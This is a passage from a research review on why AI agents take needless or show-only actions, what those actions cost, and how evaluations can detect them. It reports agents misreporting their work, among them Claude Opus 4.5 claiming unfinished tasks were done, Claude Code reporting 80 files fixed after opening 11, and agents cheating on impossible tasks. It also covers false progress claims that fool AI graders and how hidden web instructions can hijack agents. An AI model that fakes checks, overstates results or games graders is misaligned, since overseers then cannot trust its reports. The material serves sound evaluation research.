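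If an evaluator reads only the agent's final message, the agent gets as much credit for saying it ran tests as for running them, and saying so takes less work. Rewarding agents for looking careful can therefore lead them to fabricate checks as easily as to run needless ones.

### Work that people can see

Psychologists call the tendency to judge quality by effort the effort heuristic. Justin Kruger and colleagues demonstrated it in 2004 by varying only how long participants believed something had taken to make. Participants rated a poem more highly when they thought the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. When they compared two paintings, they tended to favour the one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. With pictures of medieval armour, the effect was stronger at low resolution, so people relied on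 effort more when they had trouble seeing the quality for themselves.

Later work makes the effect look less dependable. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2023 study by Ziano and colleagues that reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem. A revised attempt with the poem had mixed results. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. Whether participants inferred quality from effort depended on which idea they had in mind. A user might likewise reward an agent for testing everything twice if they think good programmers do that, but not if they admire quick work.

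In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built mock travel and dating websites that returned the same results however long the search appeared to take. During the wait, some participants saw a plain progress bar, and others saw a changing list of the airline sites that the service was supposedly searching. Those who saw the list valued the service more, rating it 5.36 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.96.

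In a second experiment, each participant used two travel sites that found the same flights at the same prices, one instantly and the other after a wait. When the slow site showed its work, 62 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 per cent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42 and 23 per cent.

Seeing the work affected ratings much more than the amount of work did. Buell and Norton told some participants that the site had searched 3 other sites and others that it had searched 36, and the number had no significant effect on ratings overall. In another experiment, people who read a long list of sites before a 30-second wait believed that the service had searched more sites than people who watched it search, but they rated it lower (4.49 compared with 5.13). Buell and Norton attribute the higher ratings to customers' gratitude for effort they can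 see. A grateful user might give an agent a good rating without believing that the extra work improved anything.

The dating site experiment also tested what happens when the result is poor. Every participant received a match with the same compatibility score, but the photograph varied. The table gives participants' average rating of the service's value, on the same 7-point scale.

| Photograph | Instant result | 15 seconds, progress bar | 15 seconds, visible search |
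|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 |
| Unattractive | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

A visible search clearly made the service seem worse when the match's photograph was unattractive. It made the service seem better when the photograph was attractive, but that effect was only marginally significant. An agent whose patch visibly breaks the booking page should therefore gain nothing from a long record of tests. The incentive to look busy is strongest when the result seems acceptable and the user can't easily tell whether it is.

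People can mistake a delay for thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They rated the answers as more thoughtful after the two longer delays (about 6.1 out of 7) than after the shortest (about 5.8). They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but their trust in the information did not change. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 thought it meant the AI was thinking or processing. The effects are small, and because the experiment tested seven ratings, the usefulness result could easily be chance.

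### Citations and displayed reasoning

The best evidence on whether people reward real AI systems for looking thorough comes from a public website, since experiments with mock websites can't show this. Visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better response. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes, using a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a response relates to its chance of winning. Longer responses tended to win (coefficient 0.334), as did responses with more citations (0.209).

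For about 800 conversations, they also used language models to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

The team limited this analysis to 800 conversations partly because running the language models was expensive. Voters had even less reason to check the cited pages, since a typical response cited about six and nobody paid them to read any. So the first step of the argument is realistic here.

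These figures are correlations, though, and responses with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. In some citations labeled irrelevant, the response had drawn an inference that went only slightly beyond the source. Voters also did not simply reward more citations, since reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were among the most popular but cited fewer sources than comparable models.

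Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site, hiding the citations so that voters couldn't see whether the model had searched. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties. However, it still did better on factual questions, where voters were rewarding what the searches had found.

Showing a model's reasoning affects people much as showing a website's work does. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI's advice more often when they could see its reasoning, even when they held relevant information that the AI lacked. In those cases, agreement rose from 77.3 per cent without the reasoning to 81.3 per cent with a brief version and 81.7 per cent with an extensive one. Again, showing more of the work made almost no difference. If users treat tool calls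 the same way, an agent would gain approval from one visible test but not from the next eight, so user approval would do little to explain why agents repeat checks many times.

People also tend to read a model's reasoning uncritically. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Readers often accepted arguments with a missing step, perhaps because they thought the step was too obvious to state.

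It is less clear whether watching an agent's steps protects users from this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users who took part in an agent's planning and execution were not significantly better at trusting it only when it deserved trust. But in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users who could inspect, question and redirect each step verified the work better. *ReTrace* (2025) found that people had to hunt for the answer in a raw reasoning record, while a structured visual display let them pick out redundant steps. The way an interface presents an agent's steps may therefore determine whether users see extra steps as diligence or waste.

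A participant in *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) liked seeing which paths an agent had explored because it "helped me trust that critical topics weren't being missed". That trust is reasonable if the display shows real coverage, but seeing a path that turned up nothing new could also increase trust. None of these studies showed people the same result with different numbers of needless actions, so the claim that extra tool calls win approval is based on analogy with findings about delays, citations and reasoning.

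### What sways an AI grader

Researchers can test AI graders more cleanly, because they can edit a trajectory and grade it again. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) did this with 800 trajectories from agents doing tasks on websites. It rewrote only the agent's stated reasoning for each action and left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then graded the original and edited versions as successes or failures.

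The edits made the graders pass many more failed runs. In one example, the agent had to book a hot-spring stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash first marked the run as a failure, but marked it as a success when the edited text included a false claim that the site had confirmed the correct date. Such false claims of progress had the largest effect. They raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V marked as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points, while more confident wording raised it by 5 to 10 points.

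The edit that most resembles acting for show made the reasoning sound slow, methodical and full of self-checks, but it had comparatively little effect. Claiming that something had worked swayed these graders much more than sounding careful did. If the same holds in training, such graders encourage false reports more than extra tests. But the experiment changed only words, and a grader might give more weight to a test it can see in the record.

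*Gaming the Judge* also compared two agents built on the same model, one told to describe problems plainly and the other to play them down. They succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks, but the graders overstated the second agent's success rate by 20 to 23 percentage points.

Warning the grader not to trust the agent's reasoning helped, but only partly. With the warning, false claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate of wrongly passed runs by 18 points instead of 27. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the increase fell from 7.5 points to 3. A rubric listing the results the task required also helped, but less consistently. A rubric that gave credit for "the agent verified its work" would instead reward visible checking directly, much as a bonus for each search rewards searching.

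*BabelJudge* (2026) tests whether graders prefer padded work. It takes a reference trajectory, appends redundant repeats of its steps, and measures how often a grader prefers the longer version. A grader that recognised the repeats as useless would have no reason to prefer it.

Graders differ in how they respond to padding in ordinary text answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three, including a Llama model, favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so Claude and GPT-4o were not simply favouring short answers. A developer using one of the first three as a grader might train an agent to pad its work, while one using Claude might train it to do less.

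Graders don't seem to be fooled by a trajectory's length alone. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) studied AI verifiers that are too ready to approve an agent's behaviour, and found that they did no worse on longer runs. The paper's explanation is that agents in long runs have usually drifted away from the task, which makes the failure easier to spot. However, those runs were long because the agents struggled, so they provide little evidence about how verifiers would judge a successful run with a few extra tests. The verifiers were more prone to approve when they were weaker than the agent they judged, which may be a growing problem if developers use cheap graders for strong agents.

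A grader with its own tools can check the result, so the first step of the argument should no longer hold. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that tools don't fully solve the problem. In one case, two graders checked a database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from an earlier screening, and it deferred to the note and marked the run as a failure. The note made the grader too harsh, whereas an agent's boasts would make it too lenient, but in either case a grader can find the right evidence and then not use it.

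### From the rating to training

A case from 2017 shows the first three steps in a simple setting. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. People judged the robot from a flat picture, their judgements became the reward, and training produced behaviour that looked right to them.

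The causes of this behaviour are harder to trace in modern agents, because developers seldom publish what their graders see or how they score it. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a report for *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) quotes Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon. Singhal says that the people who graded models' answers favoured longer ones because they looked more thorough, so models learned that length would be taken for quality. The votes in *Search Arena* fit his claim about graders, but the claim about what models learned is one scientist's account in an interview, and it concerns the length of answers. The calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is a closer match for needless tool calls, but its reported cause was a bug in the reward, not a misled grader.

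The evidence that agents carry habits from training into use is stronger for habits in general than for acting to look diligent. Yang and colleagues showed that a search habit can spread to mathematics problems where it is useless, but their training rewarded correct answers rather than the appearance of diligence. A direct demonstration would have to show that a habit reinforced because it impressed a grader continues in tasks without a grader.

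### Agents that seek apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay on apparent-success-seeking, written for Redwood Research, is the fullest attempt to connect all four steps. Greenblatt starts from how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behave in use and infers a cause in training.

Greenblatt found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Its reports often contained a long list of what it had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, and played down or didn't mention what was missing. It was most likely to skip difficult parts where it was hard to see whether the work had been done.

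In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

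AI reviewers caught many such problems but missed others, especially when nobody had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Some accepted a write-up that claimed something the agent had not achieved. Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers' scores could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated "accomplish less but look better". The weakness that *Gaming the Judge* measured therefore also appears in practical work.

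Greenblatt suggests that the problem comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices an obvious failure more readily than a missing part, training will reward an agent for skipping the parts where it might visibly fail and for not mentioning them. This is a tentative guess, and Greenblatt could not see Anthropic's training. The essay also gives few counts. Greenblatt often left agents to run for a long time on their own, and expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with an agent on typical software tasks. Others had told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

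Some readers thought the essay was too cautious about motive. One argued that models trying their hardest to do what training had rewarded would behave exactly this way, so there was no need to explain it by "subconscious" drives. Another thought a lack of ability might be the more serious problem, because a model that cannot tell good work from bad on a hard question will produce work that only looks good, to itself as well as to people, whatever its incentives.

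Developers have acknowledged some of the behaviour but explained it differently. Nolan reports that a director at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April 2026 and concluded that the agent had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

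Newer models improved in some respects. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, mostly because it could take in five times as much text. It also cheated more, though Greenblatt had begun giving it tasks that invite cheating. Anthropic reported that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the best aligned it had released. Greenblatt, who judged that model only from published documents, was doubtful. Anthropic had praised the earlier models too, and on impossible tasks Mythos Preview still cheated about 20 per cent of the time when told not to, much as its predecessors had. Even so, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that the problems in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, but was less optimistic about work that even experts find hard to judge.

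### Doing too little and doing too much

Much of what Greenblatt describes is agents doing too little work, rather than extra work. The same is true of the best-known story in Nolan's report, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to examine and fix 80 files. It reported that all 80 were done, with a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. This second-hand anecdote covers one session, but it is a clear case of fabricated checks rather than busywork, since the agent could have looked busy by opening the other 69 files.

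A single incentive can produce both patterns, because a grader that judges by appearances gives too much credit for visible work and too little for work it can't see. Suppose the agent on the booking site has fixed the date rule and a reviewer will rate the job out of 10. The agent can run the passing tests again, which adds 0.2 to the rating because it looks careful. It can also correct the old bookings in the database, which is difficult. If it succeeds, the reviewer barely notices and adds 0.3. If it fails, which happens 30 per cent of the time, an error appears and the rating drops by 2.

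- Running the tests again gains 0.2.
- Correcting the bookings changes the rating by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 2, an average loss of 0.39.

The agent gets the highest rating by skipping the bookings and repeating the tests, so it does too little of the real task and too much visible checking. If the developer deducts 0.3 for each extra action to save money, repeating the tests loses 0.1, and the agent does best by stopping at once and writing a confident report. If the reviewer examines the database and deducts 3 points for uncorrected bookings, even the risky attempt becomes worthwhile.

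These figures are invented, but both accounts describe the pressures they represent. Singhal says in Nolan's report that developers first rewarded length, then pushed for brevity to control costs, until models quietly did less than users had asked. Greenblatt likewise suspects that a penalty for length, or the risk of running out of room during training, taught models to finish early.

Greenblatt also saw Opus 4.6 skip parts of the task when it had no thorough checklist. When it had one, it spent so much time working through the steps unproductively that the results got worse overall. The extra steps were not necessarily for show, since Greenblatt had asked for them. But a user who responds to skipped work by demanding more visible checks may find that the agent does the checks and still skips the work.

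## What do needless actions cost, and what risks do they bring?

A needless action usually costs more than the length of its output suggests, because the model processes that output again at every later step. Researchers have measured the wasted money and time fairly well. Evidence that the extra output makes agents less accurate is mixed, and several other risks, such as exposure to hostile text, have been argued for but not yet measured. Cutting back on checks is also risky, because skipping one necessary check can do more harm than running several useless ones.

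### Why a needless read keeps costing money

Providers charge for each token in the prompt (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), and the harness resends the whole conversation at each step. Suppose the agent working on the booking site opens an irrelevant 5,000-token file at step 10 of a 60-step run. The harness sends the file's text to the model at each of the 50 remaining steps, which adds 250,000 input tokens. Opening the file at step 50 would add only 50,000, because 10 steps would remain.

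Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt. When the next prompt begins with the same text, they charge about a tenth of the normal price for that text. They therefore charge full price for the file once and a tenth of that price 49 times, which adds up to the price of 29,500 uncached tokens. At the Claude Sonnet prices in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), caching cuts the cost of this read from 75 cents to about 9. The paper argues that the number of steps affects the bill most, and reports that one task took anywhere from 7 to 18 steps under identical settings.

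A needless action that adds a step costs money even if it produces almost no output, because the model has to process the conversation again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In a typical step, the model received about 119,000 tokens from the cache and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Even at a tenth of the normal price, the cached tokens cost far more than the rest. The median step cost 7 cents, so repeating a test that prints one line costs roughly that much, unless the agent runs it in the same step as something useful.

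Cached text accounted for 59.5 per cent of the total cost of these sessions. That figure includes both useful and useless text, so it shows how expensive a long history is but not how much of that history was waste.

Expensive runs don't reliably do better. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times. When they ranked a model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files far more often. Comparing runs on the same task controls for task difficulty, but a run that makes an early mistake will tend to need more steps and to fail, so the repetition may not have caused the failures.

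The models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on tasks they couldn't solve. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than half a million.

### What removing the waste saves

In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) read 100 trajectories from Trae Agent, a coding agent, and found wasted text in almost all of them. Some text was useless from the start, such as cache files in a directory listing. Some repeated what the agent had already seen, and some was no longer needed, such as files the agent had opened while looking for the faulty one. An average trajectory contained 48,400 tokens, but the model processed about a million because the harness kept resending them.

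In one step, the agent ran a test suite and received 1,995 tokens of output. Of these, 1,714 listed individual tests, nearly all of which had passed, and the agent needed only the report of the single failure. The test run was still informative, and an expired file may have been informative when the agent opened it. The study therefore measures the amount of unneeded text, not the number of needless actions.

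Xiao and colleagues then built AgentDiet, which uses a cheaper model to shorten each long result two steps after it arrives. They tested it with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of tasks. Input tokens fell by 39.9 to 59.7 per cent, and total cost, including that of the cheaper model, fell by 21.1 to 35.9 per cent. The share of tasks solved changed by −1 to +2 percentage points.

An agent may need the removed text even if its success rate holds steady, because it can fetch the text again. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, the team deleted a random 75 per cent of the same long results. The agent solved 64 tasks, compared with 65 when it kept everything, but it took an average of 45 steps instead of 40.

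Later studies found it much harder to save money this way. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, tried various forms of random deletion with two agents on the same 100 tasks. When cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, none of the 42 combinations that waited two steps before deleting lowered the estimated cost, and 26 significantly raised it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, tested a version of AgentDiet in which the agent's own model did the shortening. It raised costs by 29 to 36 per cent for three models. Even at a fifth of the price, the extra calls would have raised the total by 6.5 to 8.1 per cent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8 per cent, because the agent took extra steps to reread what had been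 removed.

Deletion can cost money because a cache only works up to the first change in the prompt. The provider charges full price once for everything after that point. Yang and colleagues show that, if the agent's later actions stay the same, a deletion pays for itself when

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

where B is the number of tokens deleted, S the number that follow them, R the number of remaining steps, and c the price of a cached token relative to a fresh one. Suppose the harness deletes the irrelevant 5,000-token file at step 30, when 20,000 tokens follow it. This saves the price of 500 fresh tokens at each later step but costs 18,000 at once, so it would take 36 more steps to pay off, and the run has only 30 left. Not opening the file would have saved the whole cost.

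Xiao and colleagues also accounted for the cache discount, so caching alone doesn't explain why they found savings. Using a cheaper model contributed to those savings, and the results may depend on the agent and the length of its runs.

An agent can take fewer actions and still cost more to run. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a package of relevant code at the start, the agents made 18 to 34 per cent fewer reads and searches. But keeping the package in the prompt raised the total cost by 33 to 42 per cent, and the agents didn't solve measurably more tasks.

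### Delay and crowded contexts

Some needless actions delay the user far more than others. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step and its tools took 0.1 seconds. Only 4 per cent of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85 per cent of the time spent on tools. Rereading a file therefore adds a few seconds, while repeating a slow test suite can add minutes.

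Long contexts can also slow the model itself. Codex's median speed was about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of input, but about 29 with nearly 185,000. Claude slowed noticeably only at the longest lengths. Speeds varied widely at every length, and differences between model versions or in server load may partly explain the slowdown.

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Besides the drop on easy questions when models had a Python interpreter, the clearest problems occur when an agent's context becomes very long. Xiao and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro often got stuck making invalid tool calls until it reached the 100-step limit. On 300 tasks in several programming languages, AgentDiet cut the number of runs that hit the limit from 66 to 26. Yet the agent solved only three more tasks (22.7 per cent, up from 21.7), so most of the runs that no longer got stuck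 must have failed anyway.

Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps. Removing old results in batches raised the share of tasks it solved by 7.8 percentage points, because fewer runs exceeded the model's context limit. The same method made no measurable difference for two Qwen models. Clutter therefore seems to do the most damage when it pushes a model close to its context limit, and a few needless reads in a short run may do no harm.

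### Abandoned attempts in finished code

Agents can also leave failed attempts in the code they hand over. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026), a project from Columbia University and Google, describes an agent that repaired a memory leak in the Linux kernel. It edited and tested the code three times before the tests passed. The final patch changed 21 lines, but only three were necessary, and those three matched the human programmer's fix. The agent had no incentive to remove the others, since the tests passed either way.

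TRIM finds such leftovers by going back through the trajectory. It groups the edits that the agent made between one test run and the next, removes a group and reruns the tests. If they still pass, TRIM leaves the group out. It then repeats this with all the edits to each file, and finally with single edits.

Mathai and colleagues removed needless edits from agents' patches for 293 kernel bugs, which shortened the patches by 17.9 to 32.9 per cent, depending on the agent. The reduction across all repairs would be smaller, because these figures exclude 140 bugs that were repaired with a single edit. When the researchers asked agents to do the shortening, 3.8 to 44.9 per cent of the attempts produced an invalid or longer patch.

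TRIM could shorten only 90 of 327 patches for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the lines it removed from those patches came from scratch scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug. So agents' temporary test files can end up as clutter in the project.

A line counts as unnecessary here if the available tests pass without it. For the kernel bugs, the test was a script that triggered the original crash, so TRIM could remove a sensible safeguard against some other fault. On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM broke 3 of 330 correct patches, as judged by hidden tests. Trying an edit and abandoning it is not always needless, because a failed attempt can reveal where the fault lies, but leaving the abandoned edit in the patch is an avoidable mistake.

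### Hostile text, side effects and reviewers' time

Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or a file, hoping that an agent will follow them. Each new page the agent opens gives them another chance. As an invented example, suppose that one page in a thousand contains an instruction that would take over the agent, and that the pages are independent of one another. An agent that opens 20 pages then has a 2 per cent chance of encountering such an instruction, and an agent that opens 60 has a 5.8 per cent chance. Rerunning a test or rereading the user's own file adds little exposure, because the risk comes only from new text from outside.

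Commands can also change things outside the agent's working copy. A test suite for the booking site might send confirmation emails or leave false bookings in a shared database, and if the agent runs it three times, this could happen each time. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentLens*, a system for scoring how coding agents work, that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably when actions are irreversible. This is also an argument rather than a finding, since they studied benchmark tasks and did not measure any such damage.

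Researchers have measured the length of agents' records and patches more often than the time it takes people to read them. In one run that Sahoo and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 needed to change a single line. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent kept exploring for 57 more steps and ended by listing the same directories over and over. Those extra steps used more than 1.5 million tokens and more than doubled the length of the record that a reviewer might have to read. Mathai and colleagues argue that leftover edits also add work for reviewers, because a developer has to work out what each changed line does and why it is there. They did not time reviewers, so the extra work is plausible but the amount is unknown.

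### Checks that reassure without testing

A needless check can do the most harm when somebody relies on it. Suppose a reviewer can find any fault in the booking patch in 5 minutes. As before, the patch has a 10 per cent chance of a fault, which takes 10 minutes to repair before submission and 100 after. Inspecting the patch then takes 6 minutes on average, including repairs, while accepting it without inspection leads to an average of 10 minutes of repairs.

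Now the agent reports that a test has passed, but the test has no case for 29 February, so the patch is still 10 per cent likely to be wrong. If the reviewer assumes the test catches 70 per cent of wrong patches, they will put the chance of an error at about 3 per cent. An inspection would then seem to save only about 3 minutes on average, so a sensible reviewer would skip it. The average time lost rises from 6 minutes to 10 because the irrelevant test leads the reviewer to skip a useful inspection.

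When Claude Opus 4.5 converted a program to asynchronous code, the old tests passed because they never called the new functions. It is unclear how often passing tests like these lead people to skip their own checks. The experiments on visible effort mostly measured how people rated a service rather than what they stopped inspecting.

*AgentLens* provides indirect evidence that an agent can run checks and still leave a repair incomplete. It classified 41 successful runs as incomplete fixes that passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover what was missing. In 23 of them, the agent had run at least one check of its own. But the classification was automatic and based partly on how little a run overlapped with other successful runs, so some of the 41 may have been complete repairs that took an unusual route.

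### When the agent skips a check it needed

These drawbacks must be weighed against the harm of checking too little. Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each run, *AgentLens* combined other successful runs on the same task into a map of steps known to work. It then scored the run on how many of those steps the agent had taken and whether the agent had explored, edited and tested in a sensible order.

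Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 of the runs, or 10.7 per cent, as "lucky passes", in which the patch passed although the agent had worked poorly. In 57 of these, the agent checked nothing. The most extreme group was 19 runs that averaged about three steps and stopped without any testing, 17 of them from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers blame overconfidence, but the trajectories don't show why the model stopped.

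"Lucky" is too harsh for some of the other runs. In 15 of them, the agent found a valid but unusual solution, and in 13 of those it checked its work. The benchmark's tests may also be unreliable. One task accounts for 16 of the lucky passes, and in one of these, according to the paper, GPT-5.3-Codex never edited the program's source code. Either the tests accepted an unrepaired program or the record is missing an edit.

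Every lucky run passed, so these runs can't show how often skipping a check leads to a wrong patch. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the failure rates of tested and untested patches on the same tasks.

The results suggest that thorough work and wasted work often occur together. Redundant steps appeared in 57.2 per cent of the runs that *AgentLens* rated highest, but in only 24.6 per cent of the lucky ones. Length explains part of this, because an agent that stops after three steps has little chance to repeat itself. Even so, a developer who trained an agent only on the runs with the fewest redundant steps could end up with one that doesn't test.

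In the booking example, skipping the one reliable test raises the expected loss by 8 minutes, while repeating it needlessly wastes 1 minute. A change that makes the agent test less is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more than eight needless tests for every necessary one it loses. If a wrong patch led to a loss of 10,000 minutes instead of 100, the change would have to remove almost a thousand needless tests for every necessary one.

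## How can an evaluation tell an informative action from a needless one?

An evaluator can find exact repeats automatically, but most needless actions are not exact repeats. To recognise the others, the evaluator has to estimate what the agent would have done with a different result, or with none. Researchers do this by hiding results, or by rerunning the agent from the same point with and without the action. Both methods can make a good check look useless if it happened to pass, so the evaluator has to average over the results the check could have given. This often takes too many runs to be practical for judging a single action. Even a perfect test of usefulness would not explain why the agent took the action.

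### Exact repetition

The simplest test checks whether an agent has repeated a command when nothing has changed since it last ran it. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each action a key made from its type and arguments, so that a program could detect when an agent returned to an earlier action. The program analysed 4,000 coding runs within four minutes. In one run, the agent repeated a failed edit twice before eventually fixing the bug.

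A matching key is not enough to show that a repeated action was needless, because the agent may have changed the code between two identical test runs. The evaluator also has to compare the files, databases and anything else that the command reads. In a sealed environment, the evaluator can confirm that nothing else affects the output. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 recorded actions, each executed three more times, gave the same output every time. On the live web, the output can change for reasons the evaluator cannot check.

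An agent learns nothing from repeating a command if the state hasn't changed and the earlier output is still in its context. No other check gives as firm a verdict as looking for such repeats, but it can wrongly flag a useful rerun of a flaky test or a second reading of a file that has dropped out of the agent's context. It also misses needless actions that aren't exact repeats. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which feeds corrupted tool output to data-analysis agents, warns that extra calls don't prove that an agent checked the output properly. The agent may redo the same computation or consult the same unreliable source in another way.

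### Success without the tool

An action might be needless if the model can do the task without it. *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes some tasks whose answers only a tool can supply, such as a real-time price, and others that need no tool. It labels missing calls on the first kind separately from unnecessary calls on the second, so a model can't score well by always or never calling tools.

For ordinary tasks, evaluators let the model try several times without the tool, but a few attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time would still succeed in eight attempts out of eight about once in twenty. This method also judges only the task as a whole, so if a question needs a search, it doesn't show whether the agent's twelfth search was useful. It can also make a worthwhile test look unnecessary, because the agent on the booking site would submit a correct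 patch nine times in ten without testing it.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) applies the idea to single steps. It removes one step from a successful run, replays the other recorded actions and labels the step necessary if the task now fails. In a simulated household, an agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It first looked in two unrelated drawers, then took six steps to find, pick up, clean and deliver the knife. Removing any one of those six steps made the task fail.

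Deleting an action and replaying the rest works as a test for actions that change something, but not for actions that only gather information. The agent chose its later actions using that information, so they still reflect it after the evaluator deletes the step that provided it. If we delete the search and the file read from the booking run and replay the edit, the patch is still correct. The evaluator would label both steps redundant, although the agent could not have found the faulty line without them.

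### Predicting the result

If the agent already knows what a result will be, the action can't inform it. The evaluator can test this by asking a side question in a copy of the conversation, as in the failing-tool experiment. Here the question is how likely the agent thinks each result is. If the agent gives a result probability *p*, that result has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose the agent gives its first test of the booking patch a 0.9 chance of passing. A pass would carry 0.15 bits of surprise and a failure 3.32 bits. The evaluator should score the test by the probability-weighted average, 0.47 bits, because scoring it by the actual result would make it look nearly worthless whenever it passed. For a second run of a deterministic test, the average is zero.

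Researchers can also skip the question and measure the probability that the model assigns to the text of the result. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) does this twice, once with only the tool's description and once with the whole history of the run. It uses the comparison to study faulty tool responses, since a result can look normal for the tool but contradict what the agent saw earlier. The same comparison might help find needless actions, because their results should be hard to predict from the tool's description but almost certain given the history.

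Raw text is a poor basis for this measure because a test log's timestamp and running time can change on every run. The evaluator should first reduce the results to categories that matter, such as pass and fail. Even then, a surprising result can be useless, as when the syrup price lowered the profit without changing the best recipe.

Overconfidence causes the opposite error, making a test look needless when it is most needed, because an agent that is certain its patch is right will predict a pass. The evaluator can correct for this by comparing the agent's predictions with outcomes across many runs. If tests that the agent expects to pass fail one time in ten, 0.9 is the better estimate of the chance that such a test will pass.

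### Hiding or changing the result

The next test asks whether the result affected what the agent did. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, replace the result of an action with the words "No information found" and measure how much less likely the agent's actual next action becomes:

score = log π(next action | history, result) − log π(next action | history, placeholder)

As before, π is the model's probability for an action. The score is an average over the tokens in that action. The method needs no new runs, because the model only has to process a finished trajectory again. In the analysis, good actions averaged 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. Average scores varied by less than 10 per cent across four versions of the placeholder.

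*IG-Search* (2026) makes a similar substitution but measures progress towards the right answer. It compares the model's confidence in that answer after reading the documents it found with its confidence after reading random ones. The evaluator must know the answer, so the method suits benchmarks better than ordinary use. *CIGPO* (2026), another training method based on information gain, found an average total gain of 4.06 in correct runs and 2.10 in wrong ones. As the paper points out, easier questions may explain the difference.

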